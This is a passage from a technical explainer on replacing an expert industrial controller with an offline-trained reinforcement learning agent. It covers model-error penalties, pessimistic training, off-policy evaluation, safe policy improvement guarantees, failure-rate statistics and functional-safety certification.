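Disagreement between the models can reveal when an action is dangerous. MOReL measures disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. Here, the gap is 1.5 times the distance between the agent's action and the expert's, which is 2.1x at u = +x. Suppose the agent chooses its action to maximise −x′² − λ × gap, where x′ is one model's prediction. The table shows what happens at x = 0.5, ignoring disturbances, if that model is the wrong one or the correct one.

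| λ | Action learned in the wrong model | True next deviation | Action learned in the correct model | True next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.70 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.55 | −0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, the wrong model makes the deviation grow from 0.5 to 0.7. Setting λ to 0.2 stops the growth, and setting it to 0.3 brings the agent back to the expert's action. But the penalty depends only on the distance from the expert, so it suppresses good changes as strongly as bad ones. With λ at 0.3, the agent reproduces the expert even when its model is perfect, so the owner gains nothing by replacing the controller.

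Engineers can't tell from the logs which model is correct, so they can't choose λ by looking at the results. Benchmark studies avoid this problem. Ni and colleagues, for example, tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Published scores therefore reflect good settings that a plant owner may not find. As a partial substitute, engineers can compare u with the model's actual errors in an operating mode reserved for testing, and raise λ if u is too small there.

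### When every model makes the same mistake

A disagreement penalty fails completely if the models are wrong in the same way, as they are when the feed sensor is missing from the historian. The gap between their predictions is then zero for every action, so the agent sets u = +x without penalty.

This can happen even without a hidden cause. Five models fitted to different samples of the logs by the least-squares routine that is biased toward small coefficients would all give the effect of heating the same wrong sign and nearly the same wrong size. They would agree because of that bias, not because of evidence about the heater.

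Neural networks with different random starting weights usually disagree more, but they may not cover all the possibilities. Engineers can do better by deliberately building models that fit the logs but differ in the direction, size or delay of each action's effect. They should then remove any that fail the step test or contradict basic physics. If they cannot build two models that fit equally well but respond differently to an action, the logs probably determine that action's effect, provided the logs include every important cause.

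### Training against the worst plausible model

Another remedy trains the agent to do well even in the least favourable model:

max over π of min over m in M of J(π, m),

where M is the set of models consistent with the logs. Ni and colleagues describe most pessimistic methods as versions of this problem. In an adversarial method that Sims and colleagues attribute to Rigter and colleagues, the model is an opponent in a two-player game and changes to lower the agent's return while the agent tries to raise it.

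On the temperature plant, choosing the rule with the best worst case across the three models reproduces the expert controller. With the rule u = −kx, the models multiply each deviation by 0.9 − 0.5k, 1.1 − k and 0.5 + 0.5k. At k = 0.4, all three factors are 0.7. A larger k raises the third factor, and a smaller k raises the other two. The largest factor is therefore smallest at k = 0.4, which is the value the expert already uses.

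The result changes once the logs contain some independent variation in the action. In the earlier audit example, small random variations narrowed the effect of heating, b, to between 0.39 and 0.61. Every model in that range multiplies the deviation by 0.7 − b(k − 0.4). The rule with the best worst case is now k = 1.8, which is also the best rule for the true plant, and no model in the range predicts that more than 15% of a deviation will remain after one step. Pessimism sacrifices almost no performance here because the effect of heating can be estimated from the logs. Adding variation to the logs is therefore likely to help more than improving the training algorithm.

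### Constraints that allow for model error

The same idea can protect a limit. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the uncertainty to the predicted cost instead of subtracting it from the reward:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + κu(sₜ, aₜ))] ≤ C

They prove that if κu is large enough to cover the model's error, any policy that meets this constraint in the model also meets the original one in the real system. For a system with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, they derive a suitable u from n(s, a), the number of times the data contain each combination:

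u(s, a) = √[ |S| / (8n(s, a)) × ln(4|S||A|/δ) ]

The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ. For a small plant with 100 states, 10 actions and 1,000 records of each state-action pair, u is 0.38 when δ = 0.05. If γ is 0.9 and each step costs at most 1, the theory requires κ = 9, which adds 3.4 to the cost of every step. The added cost totals 34, although the true total can never exceed 10, so no policy would qualify. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can become impossible to satisfy, and use a smaller, adjustable κ instead.

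Their method adjusts κ after each live episode:

κ ← κ + α(J_c − C),

where J_c is the cost the agent actually incurred. If the agent broke the limit, κ rises and the next policy is more cautious. Offline training has no such feedback, because the only way to learn that κ was too low would be to break a limit on the plant. Engineers have to fix κ beforehand.

For a limit that must hold at every step, a simpler rule is to allow an action only if every model in the ensemble predicts a safe next state. In the temperature plant, all three predictions must stay within ±0.8. At x = 0.5, this allows any action from −1.1 to +0.25, including the best one, −0.9. At x = 1, it allows only −0.6 to −0.3. The expert's action is always allowed, so the agent always has a safe choice.

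Under this rule, an agent trained in the wrong model could control the temperature poorly, but it would not break the limit if at least one of the three models is right. Unlike the reward penalty, the constraint doesn't force the agent to copy the expert when the plant is far from danger. Engineers can therefore be strict about limits and less cautious about performance. The protection disappears if all three models share a mistake.

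### Errors that enter through the value estimates

Sims and colleagues challenged the assumption behind most of these remedies that failures come from errors in the world model. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the uncertainty penalties became zero. If model errors had been the only problem, the agents should have improved. Instead, on the dataset that mixes medium and expert recordings, the walking robot's score fell from 115 to 8 and the hopping robot's from 113 to 6.

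The cause was the short rollouts. After k steps, a rollout may end in a state that no rollout can reach earlier, which Sims and colleagues call an edge-of-reach state. Step 3 of the training loop uses that state's estimated value as a target but never corrects the estimate, because the agent never acts from there. If the initial estimate is too high, the policy steers towards the state, and the error spreads to the states before it.

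The temperature plant has such states too. Under the expert, its deviations eventually stay within 0.67. If rollouts last one step and start from the expert's records, an agent can push the deviation to 0.9 but never act from there. The value estimate at x = 0.9 is then whatever the network happens to output. A simple check is to look for value estimates above zero, which must be wrong because every reward in this plant is zero or negative. With other rewards, no estimate should exceed r_max/(1 − γ).

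In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, about 0.4% of the states used in training, and this was enough to fix the problem. Their practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains N value functions and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Value functions tend to disagree about states they have never been trained on, so taking the lowest estimate counteracts overestimation. With the true simulator, RAVL scored 104 for the walking robot and 107 for the hopping robot. Sims and colleagues concluded that uncertainty penalties had been working partly by accident, since uncertainty also tends to be high at the edge of reach.

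The effect varies between systems. On one dataset for a running robot, the perfect model lowered the score only from 75 to 72. Sims and colleagues note that learned models of these benchmark robots are very accurate, which makes value errors look relatively more important. Chen and colleagues found a related effect in another algorithm. Their offline agents did worse than the agent that had collected the data, even when given an equivalent world model.

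A plant's model is unlikely to be as accurate as the benchmark robots' models, so training should guard against both kinds of error. Engineers should repeat the training checks whenever they improve the model, because a more accurate model reduces the penalty, which may have been hiding a value error.

### Long rollouts, action chunks and Bayesian agents

More recent methods lengthen the rollout so that training depends less on value estimates. After H steps, the target becomes

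r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(s_H, π(s_H)).

With γ = 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. A plant with γ = 0.9 needs far fewer steps, because the weight falls to 0.5% after 50. But the imagined rewards in a long rollout are accurate only if the model stays accurate for that long.

Ni and colleagues made long rollouts work in their algorithm, NEUBAY. It trains 100 models and uses one for each rollout. A rollout ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logs. NEUBAY also normalises the features inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. With a stricter stopping rule, which shortened the rollouts, the average score on the main robot benchmark fell from 80 to 23.

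NEUBAY takes a Bayesian approach. It treats the models as equally plausible and maximises the average return across them, without penalising uncertainty. The agent has a memory, so it can work out during operation which model fits best. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data contain plays of only one, which pays out half the time. An agent with a strong penalty on uncertainty always plays that machine, while a Bayesian agent briefly tries the other and switches if it pays better.

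Averaging the next squared deviation over the three temperature models gives the rule u = −0.87x. On the true plant, this rule reduces each deviation to 0.47x, which is better than the expert's 0.7x. But if heating really cooled the plant, the factor would be 0.93, and a persistent disturbance could push the deviation to 3, three times the limit. An agent with a memory would do better by trying an action and watching the response. Offline training was meant to avoid such experiments on the live plant, so the owner should approve this as an experiment.

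The results also suggest that NEUBAY is less suited to an expert controller's logs than to other kinds of data. Across 33 datasets, it was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods. It ranked among the best on 5 of 11 datasets with poor-quality behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with reasonably good behaviour and narrow coverage, which most resemble an expert's logs. On one of those 15, adding a small penalty raised its score from 54 to 106.

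*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) reaches long horizons with fewer predictions. Its model takes a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and directly predicts the state after the last one. With chunks of 10 actions, a 100-step rollout needs only 10 predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. To keep the agent from exploiting the model, a policy trained to imitate the recorded chunks proposes several candidates, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value.

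This method did best among the model-based methods tested on difficult robot tasks, with datasets of up to 100 million steps. A plant that records one step every second collects that many in just over three years. But the method can only choose among behaviours the cloned policy has learned. If the expert always sets u = −0.4x, all the proposals are nearly identical, so choosing among them makes little difference.

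Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if the model is readable. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents based on large language models the source code of simulated environments and asked them to write control programs. The programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with much less trial and error. A plant has no source code, but a coding agent could similarly read a world model made of physical equations. The resulting program would be easier to inspect than a neural network, though it could exploit errors in the equations as a trained agent can.

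### Learning without a world model

Some methods avoid model exploitation by learning directly from the logs. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which HOFLON uses for comparison, never estimates the value of an action that isn't in the data. It fits a state value V(s) by minimising

|τ − 1(d < 0)| d², where d = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and 1(d < 0) equals 1 if d is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, recorded actions that did better than V count nine times as much as those that did worse, so V moves towards the results of the better actions. Q(s, a) then learns from r + γV(s′). Finally, the policy copies the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β(Q − V)) so that better ones count more.

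HOFLON was designed for start-ups and for changes from one product grade to another. It has no policy network. Before deployment, it learns two functions from the logs:

- Q̂(s, a) predicts the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action.
- φ(s, a) measures how unfamiliar a combination of state and action is. An autoencoder trained on the logged combinations reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and φ is the size of that error.

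At each step on the plant, a numerical solver chooses the action that maximises

Q̂(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖²,

where a_prev is the previous action. For the reactor, the search took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible when the controller acts every half hour. Engineers can change the weights on unfamiliarity and abrupt moves without retraining anything.

The researchers tested HOFLON on two simulated plants. For the reactor start-up, they generated 100 training runs with PI controllers whose gains were multiplied by random factors between 0.3 and 1. On the paper machine, HOFLON had to raise the paper's weight from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7% to 17% while keeping its moisture at 9%. On both plants, HOFLON's average reward over 100 test runs was higher than the reward of the best run in its training data. IQL did worse than HOFLON on both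 plants, and on the reactor it also did worse than the PI controllers it had learned from.

These are good results for a method that needs no model of the plant, but the comparison favoured the method. Most of the recorded controllers had weaker gains than the base tuning, so a well-tuned controller might have done better than the best recorded run. The researchers also built their version of IQL from decision trees rather than the usual neural networks, and other versions might do better.

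HOFLON has its own weaknesses. Q̂ predicts what happens if the recorded controllers take over after the chosen action, although HOFLON stays in control. HOFLON's only hard limits are the actuator ranges. φ measures familiarity, not safety, so a combination from a badly oscillating start-up counts as familiar. If the logs came from one fixed controller, they would contain only one action for each state, and both HOFLON and IQL would have little room to improve on that controller.

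A world model helps more when the agent must do something that is not in the logs. Yu and colleagues recorded a simulated robot learning to run, then changed the reward so that it also had to jump. Their world-model method, MOPO, scored about 4,000, more than twice the score of the best recorded run. The best method without a world model scored about 1,100. The recordings covered the robot's whole learning history, so they were much more varied than ordinary plant logs.

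A method like HOFLON is a sensible first attempt for a plant with many recorded start-ups under different operators or tunings, because it needs no long predictions. The world model is worth the extra work if the owner needs to predict when the plant will cross a limit, or wants to operate it far outside past practice and has the data to support that.

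## Estimating live performance before the first live action

Engineers usually train several agents, varying the penalties, rollout lengths and random starting weights, and may end up with dozens of candidates. Before any candidate has acted on the plant, they have to pick one and decide whether it would beat the expert controller. They can measure the expert's performance from the logs, so the hard part is estimating how well the agents would perform.

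How accurate an estimate must be depends on how much room for improvement the expert leaves. In the four-tank task described earlier, the expert earned 98% as much as an agent trained on the task itself. In a simulated glass furnace that Berthelot and colleagues also tested, the figure was 80%. An estimate with a 10% error might justify replacing the furnace's expert, but it would be useless for the tanks.

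### Why the training model cannot judge its own agent

The easiest score to compute is an agent's return in the world model that trained it. This score is circular because training has already searched for actions whose returns the model overestimates. The table shows the predicted mean squared deviation for each agent from the temperature plant in all three models that fit the logs. Lower is better, and the (0.9, 0.5) model is the true plant.

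| Controller | In (0.9, 0.5) | In (1.1, 1.0) | In (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, u = −0.4x | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Agent from (0.9, 0.5), u = −1.8x | 0.013 | 0.026 | grows without limit |
| Agent from (1.1, 1.0), u = −1.1x | 0.015 | 0.013 | grows without limit |
| Agent from (0.5, −0.5), u = +x | grows without limit | grows without limit | 0.013 |

Every agent halves the expert's figure when it is scored in the model it was trained in, even the agent that heats a plant that is already too hot. Picking the best of many candidates adds another bias. If 20 candidates are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, the winner's score is too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of that error on average.

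A separately trained evaluation model removes part of the problem. Engineers fit it to periods that the training model never used, preferably with a different type of model. If the agent's strategy exploits errors specific to the training model, it will probably fail in the evaluation model. But both models can still learn the same mistakes from the logs, such as the reversed heating effect when the feed sensor is missing. The evaluation model also stops being an independent test if engineers keep adjusting the training until the scores on it improve, so they should hold back another model and other data for the final decision.

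If engineers have ever retuned the expert, they can test the evaluation against the logs. Suppose the logs contain one period with u = −0.4x and another with u = −0.8x. Engineers fit the three models to the first period and use them to predict the mean squared deviation in the second. The models predict 0.018, 0.015 and 0.070, and the recorded value is 0.018, so the first model is the right one. The test assumes that the plant and its disturbances did not change between the periods.

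Some researchers use the agent's own value estimates instead. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, ranks agents trained with different settings by their average estimated value at the end of training. In its tests, agents that had learned nothing useful had both low estimates and low real returns, so the estimates could screen out obvious failures. They are less useful for choosing among the top-ranked agents, because an estimate can also be high due to overestimation.

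### Reweighting the recorded runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data recorded under another. Importance weighting does this without a model of the plant, by counting a recorded run more heavily if the agent would have been more likely than the expert to produce it:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σᵢ WᵢGᵢ, where Wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gᵢ is the discounted return of run i, π is the agent's policy, π_b is the policy that produced the logs, and n is the number of runs. Suppose each run has one step, the old controller chose high or low flow with equal probability, and the agent always chooses high flow. Each high-flow record then gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each low-flow record gets 0, so the estimate is the average result of high flow.

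The method fails when the expert is deterministic. At x = 0.5, the expert in the temperature plant always sets u = −0.2, and the best agent sets u = −0.9. The expert never chooses −0.9, so the weight for that action is undefined. The logged action, −0.2, has a weight of zero because the agent would never choose it. Every run therefore has zero weight, and the estimated return is 0. Rewards in this plant are never positive, so 0 is the best possible score, and almost any agent that differs from the expert would receive it. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 0/0 here.

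Online advertising has the same problem. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that the highest bidder in an ad auction always wins, so every other ad has zero probability in the logs. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) avoids the problem for ranked lists by using the randomness in what users click, but a plant has no users. If the expert is made of if-else rules, its logs do contain a little information near the thresholds. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses such cases, which lie close to the boundary between two actions. If the expert opens a vent at 80 °C, records at 79.9 °C and 80.1 °C come from nearly the same state but contain different actions. Comparing them can show the vent's effect at 80 °C, but not at 60 °C.

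Smoothing an estimated policy can hide the missing probabilities. The medical study *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) estimated the clinicians' policy by behaviour cloning and mixed in a 5% uniform choice over all actions, which prevents division by zero. Applied to a deterministic expert, the same step would give positive probability to actions the expert never took, but it would add no data about their effects.

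Even when the old controller varied its actions, each run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If the agent is 1.1 times as likely as the old controller to take each recorded action, a 100-step run gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate.

The average of W² is roughly the number of logged runs worth one live run. Suppose the old controller chose between two actions with equal probability. An agent that chooses the first with probability 0.55 has ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, and over 100 steps the average of W² is 2.7, which is practical. An agent that chooses it with probability 0.9 has ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, and the average is about 3 × 10²¹. Importance weighting can therefore evaluate small changes to a randomised controller, or short episodes, but not a new way of running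 the plant.

Newer methods avoid the product of per-step probability ratios by using the occupancy ratio, which compares how often the agent and the old controller visit each combination of state and action. The logs must still contain the combinations the agent would visit. In the temperature plant, the expert's records all lie on the line u = −0.4x and the agent's on u = −1.8x, so the two overlap only at x = 0.

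### Fitted values and the doubly robust estimate

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates the agent's value function from recorded steps, without multiplying weights. It repeats the following regression until Q stops changing:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function Q that minimises Σ [Q(s, a) − r − γQₖ(s′, π(s′))]²

The sum is over the logs. The calculation is like the value update in the training loop, except that the policy stays fixed. The estimated return is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over starting states.

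FQE always returns a number, even with a deterministic expert, which makes it easier to misuse than importance weighting. In the temperature plant, engineers could add any multiple of (u + 0.4x)² to the fitted Q without changing its error on any record, because the term is zero at every recorded action. At the agent's action, u = −1.8x, the term equals 1.96x², so the estimate for the agent depends on how the network extrapolates. FQE can also diverge. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often did so on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method.

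The doubly robust estimate starts with the fitted values and uses importance weights to correct them. Working backwards from the end of each run, it computes

V̂ₜ = Q̂(sₜ, π(sₜ)) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where ρₜ is the probability ratio for one step. In the one-step flow example, suppose Q̂ predicts 10 for high flow but the high-flow records average 12. Half the records have a weight of 2 and an error of 2, so the correction adds 2 and gives the right answer. As *GrowthHacker* (2025) explains for one-step decisions, the estimate is unbiased if either the fitted values or the old controller's probabilities are correct.

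This protection also disappears with a deterministic expert. ρₜ is zero wherever the agent disagrees with the expert, so only Q̂ remains. The medical study reports model rollouts, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate side by side, which is sensible when clinicians' decisions vary. On a deterministic controller's logs, FQE and the doubly robust estimate would be the same, so their agreement would not be evidence that either is accurate.

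### Choosing an estimator without the true answer

Off-policy evaluation methods have their own settings, such as network size and learning rate. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because using off-policy evaluation to tune the training requires another way to tune the evaluation. Choosing the candidate with the smallest error on held-out data, as is usual in machine learning, does not work well for value functions.

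Suppose a process step leads with equal probability to a batch worth 0 or a batch worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct values are 0 and 10 for the batches and 4.5 for the step before them. With these values, the squared temporal-difference errors average 20.25 per run, because the step's outcome can't be predicted. A value function that keeps 4.5 for the step but rates the batches at 2.2 and 7.8 averages only 11.2, so it scores better on the held-out test even though it is wrong.

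Liu and colleagues' alternative, LSTD-Tournament, compares candidate value functions with each other. Each candidate Qᵢ receives the score

maxₖ | average of Qₖ(s, a) [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))] |

and the lowest score wins. Because the method averages the errors before taking their size, random errors cancel out. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, it was more reliable than the alternatives, including more complicated selectors that had access to the candidate simulators. Choosing the simulator with the smallest prediction error worked badly when the system was noisy. For most methods, accuracy fell as the share of data from the policy under evaluation fell.

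*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026), the newest comparison, uses the differences between candidates as the multipliers. On the hopping robot, the simplest version of this method had an average error of 1.78, compared with 6.75 for the held-out squared error. With poor coverage, the simplest version's error rose to 5.26.

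A broader test covered four simulated robots, five qualities of data and eleven policies, or 220 cases in all. For each case, the methods chose among 60 FQE estimates. The best methods had an average error of about 0.59 times the gap between the best and worst policies in that environment, which is large enough to make a mediocre policy look like the best one. Rankings can be more accurate than this suggests if the errors affect all policies equally. But deciding whether to replace an expert requires comparing the agent's estimated return with the expert's actual return, which does not share those errors.

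Importance weighting improved the results when van der Laan and colleagues ensured that about one in ten logged runs followed the policy being evaluated, but an expert controller's logs contain no runs by the agent.

### Promising not to do worse than the expert

Safe policy improvement asks for a guarantee instead of an estimate. The new policy must satisfy

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ,

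where ζ is the loss the owner is willing to accept. High-confidence policy improvement obtains this from importance weighting: it calculates a lower confidence bound on the agent's return and accepts the agent only if the bound exceeds the expert's return. Suppose the return varies between runs by 10% of its mean. To establish an estimated gain of 2% at 95% confidence, engineers need about 68 live runs, or about 180 logged runs if the average of W² is 2.7. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps.

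Testing many candidates weakens the guarantee. If 20 agents are no better than the expert and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Engineers should choose one candidate and then test it on fresh data, or divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among all 20.

Laroche and colleagues' method, baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), changes the old policy only where the logs contain enough examples. It counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the old probability of that action. The remaining probability goes to the best action that meets the threshold. For example, if the old controller chose three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third falls below the threshold, the new policy keeps 0.1 for the third and gives 0.9 to the better of the other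 two. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the method to plants run by people, where the old policy has to be estimated from the logs.

If the expert is deterministic, SPIBB returns it unchanged, so the guarantee holds but performance does not improve. In each state, every action the expert does not choose has a count of zero in the data and keeps its old probability of zero.

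### How much data the guarantees need

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested these guarantees in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, in work involving Siemens. In their benchmark, a boat moves on a river with 25 positions, using five actions. The reward is higher the closer the boat stays to a waterfall, but the boat returns to the start if it falls over, much as some plants earn most near a limit. Their hand-written controller was deterministic, so they made 10% or 20% of its decisions random to record other actions.

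For SPIBB, the number of times the logs must contain a state and action before the policy may change there is

N = 32V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ),

where V is the largest possible return in size, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With V = 20, γ = 0.95, ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million. The paper prints 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95. Either number makes the method unusable here, and the guarantee would still allow a loss of 8 from a controller that earns 29.5.

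Another method, DUIPI, needed less data. It estimates the uncertainty of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the value. The table shows its results over 10,000 trials. The time column assumes half-hour steps. The best possible return is 43.1.

| Steps in the logs | Time to record them | Guaranteed return | Average return in the worst 1% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
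| 10,000 | 7 months | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 5.7 years | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 29 years | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 57 years | 37.6 | 38.0 |

The guaranteed performance took 100,000 steps to reach the old controller's level, on a problem with 25 states and deliberate randomness. The guarantee relies on an approximate variance and assumes normally distributed values. Owners have reason to examine such assumptions closely, because Scholl and colleagues also showed that a published safety proof for a softer version of SPIBB used an assumption that does not hold in general.

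*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the data requirement by proving bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. Even removing the 2^|S| term from the formula would leave about 680,000 visits per state and action for the river. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the requirement further when engineers know how the probabilities in different states are related.

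These guarantees apply mainly to systems with few states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to learned world models, but its agent trains by acting in the real environment, which the replacement proposal rules out.

More realistic industrial tests measure performance but do not guarantee it. The Industrial Benchmark is a simulator that imitates common difficulties in controlling gas and wind turbines, including delayed rewards, complex noise and conflicting goals. In *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) found that simple methods did best on it, whether they used model rollouts or learned directly from the logs with light restrictions. Hybrids of the two approaches had severe difficulties. An owner should therefore include simple agents among the candidates.

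The benchmark's data are often more informative than a plant's logs. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses batches of 100,000 samples from three controllers with varying amounts of exploration, including none. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024), the controller that stands in for a human technician has 33% randomness added. Before relying on a benchmark result, an owner should check how much randomness the recorded controller had.

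### Average performance and rare failures

A reward penalty allows an agent to trade safety for profit, and an average return can hide that trade. An agent that saves €100 per hour but causes a €500,000 shutdown once every 10,000 hours still appears to be €50 per hour ahead. If the logs contained no shutdowns, the estimate would be the same or higher.

Limits that hold with high probability at each step can also mislead. Bloor and colleagues include limits of this form in their general statement of the control problem. A year has 17,520 half-hour steps, so a 99.9% chance of staying within a limit at each step permits an average of 17.5 violations a year. The "worst 1%" in the river experiment refers to the trials that produced the worst policies, not to rare accidents, and each policy's score is still an average over time.

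*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) treats performance and safety as separate guarantees. It combines safe policy improvement with a shield that restricts the agent to actions that are safe with high probability, given the data and a list of unsafe states. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects whole recorded runs without violations for the agent to imitate. This requires only enough safe runs and avoids reweighting individual steps, which takes an ever wider range of weights as runs get longer. But an agent that imitates the expert's safe runs has little room to improve on them.

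Operating time can establish a failure rate directly, but it takes very long. Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free hours that a rate of p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

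Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 34 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Thirty-four identical plants could supply the 300,000 hours in a year, provided their failures are independent and they all run the same unchanged agent. A two-week trial without a failure shows only that the rate is below about one in 112 hours.

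The expert's decades of safe operation do not count towards the agent's hours of safe operation, and simulated hours establish the agent's failure rate only in the simulator. For rare failures, engineers have to rely on other evidence, such as a deliberate search for failures or a formal proof that the agent stays within its limits.

### What each kind of evidence permits

At most, an offline score can justify shadow operation, in which the agent receives live data while the expert keeps control, or a request for a limited live trial. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that actively choosing which candidates to test and fine-tune makes better use of scarce live hours than committing to one candidate or dividing the hours equally. But fine-tuning produces a new agent that the earlier evidence does not cover, so a trial meant to support replacing the expert should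 keep the agent fixed.

A request for a live trial needs separate evidence that the agent will respect the plant's limits, however good its estimated return.

| Evidence | Reject the agent if | A good result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the model that trained it | It does worse than the expert in the same model | More offline tests |
| Return in separately fitted models that pass the step test | Any plausible model predicts a broken limit, unless new data rule that model out | Shadow operation |
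| FQE or doubly robust estimate from a deterministic expert's logs | The estimate diverges or exceeds the highest possible return | More offline tests |
| Importance-weighted estimate from logs with known random variation | The upper confidence bound is below the expert's return | Request for a limited live trial, if the lower bound exceeds the expert's return |
| Safe policy improvement guarantee | The permitted loss is more than the owner can accept | Request for a limited live trial, if the plant meets the method's assumptions |
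| n failure-free hours with the same agent on the same type of plant | The observed failures rule out the required rate | Request for a limited live trial, if 3/n is below the rate the owner can accept for the trial |

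## Arguing that the replacement is safe enough to certify

The evidence that the agent will stay within the plant's limits has to convince an insurer, an assessment body or a regulator. The expert controller's approval is of little help.

### Why the old approval does not carry over

An approval for control equipment applies to one configuration of hardware and software version. It also covers how engineers specified, wrote and tested the program, and sets conditions of use, such as a temperature range or an interval between tests. The approval relies on a hazard analysis, which lists what can go wrong and which protection deals with it. Formal certificates are most common for safety equipment. Many expert controllers have no certificate of their own, and the plant's hazard analysis includes only assumptions about their behaviour, such as that the controller never opens two particular valves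 together.

An agent with the same inputs and outputs as the old controller has little else in common with it. Training has replaced the original development process, and the existing hazard analysis describes the old controller. US process safety rules exempt a change from formal review only if it is a "replacement in kind", meaning that it meets the original design specification, as a new pump of the same type usually does. The agent does not qualify, because the owner is installing it to act differently from the old controller.

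Suppose a network upgrade delays every heating correction in the temperature plant by one step. If the deviation starts at zero, the expert still keeps it within 0.67 under the worst possible sequence of disturbances, the same as without the delay, so its hazard analysis could correctly list the delay as harmless. The best agent, u = −1.8x, reads the same sensor and adjusts the same heater. It keeps the deviation within 0.2 without the delay, but with the delay it overshoots repeatedly, and the worst sequence pushes the deviation past 2.5, more than twice the limit.

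### What the functional safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If a function rarely has to act, it may fail on at most one demand in 100 at SIL 2 and one in 1,000 at SIL 3.

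Testing alone can rarely establish that software is this reliable, so IEC 61508 relies heavily on the development process. Engineers trace each requirement to a part of the program and to a test, and analyse the impact of every later change. A neural network has no part that corresponds to a particular requirement, and retraining can alter its response in every state. The standard's 2010 edition advises against artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, and contains no procedure for assessing a learned controller.

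An agent outside the safety function does not need a SIL. Under IEC 61511, engineers may credit an ordinary control system like this with at most the tenfold risk reduction mentioned earlier, and they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). They therefore cannot give a better controller extra safety credit, however good its record.

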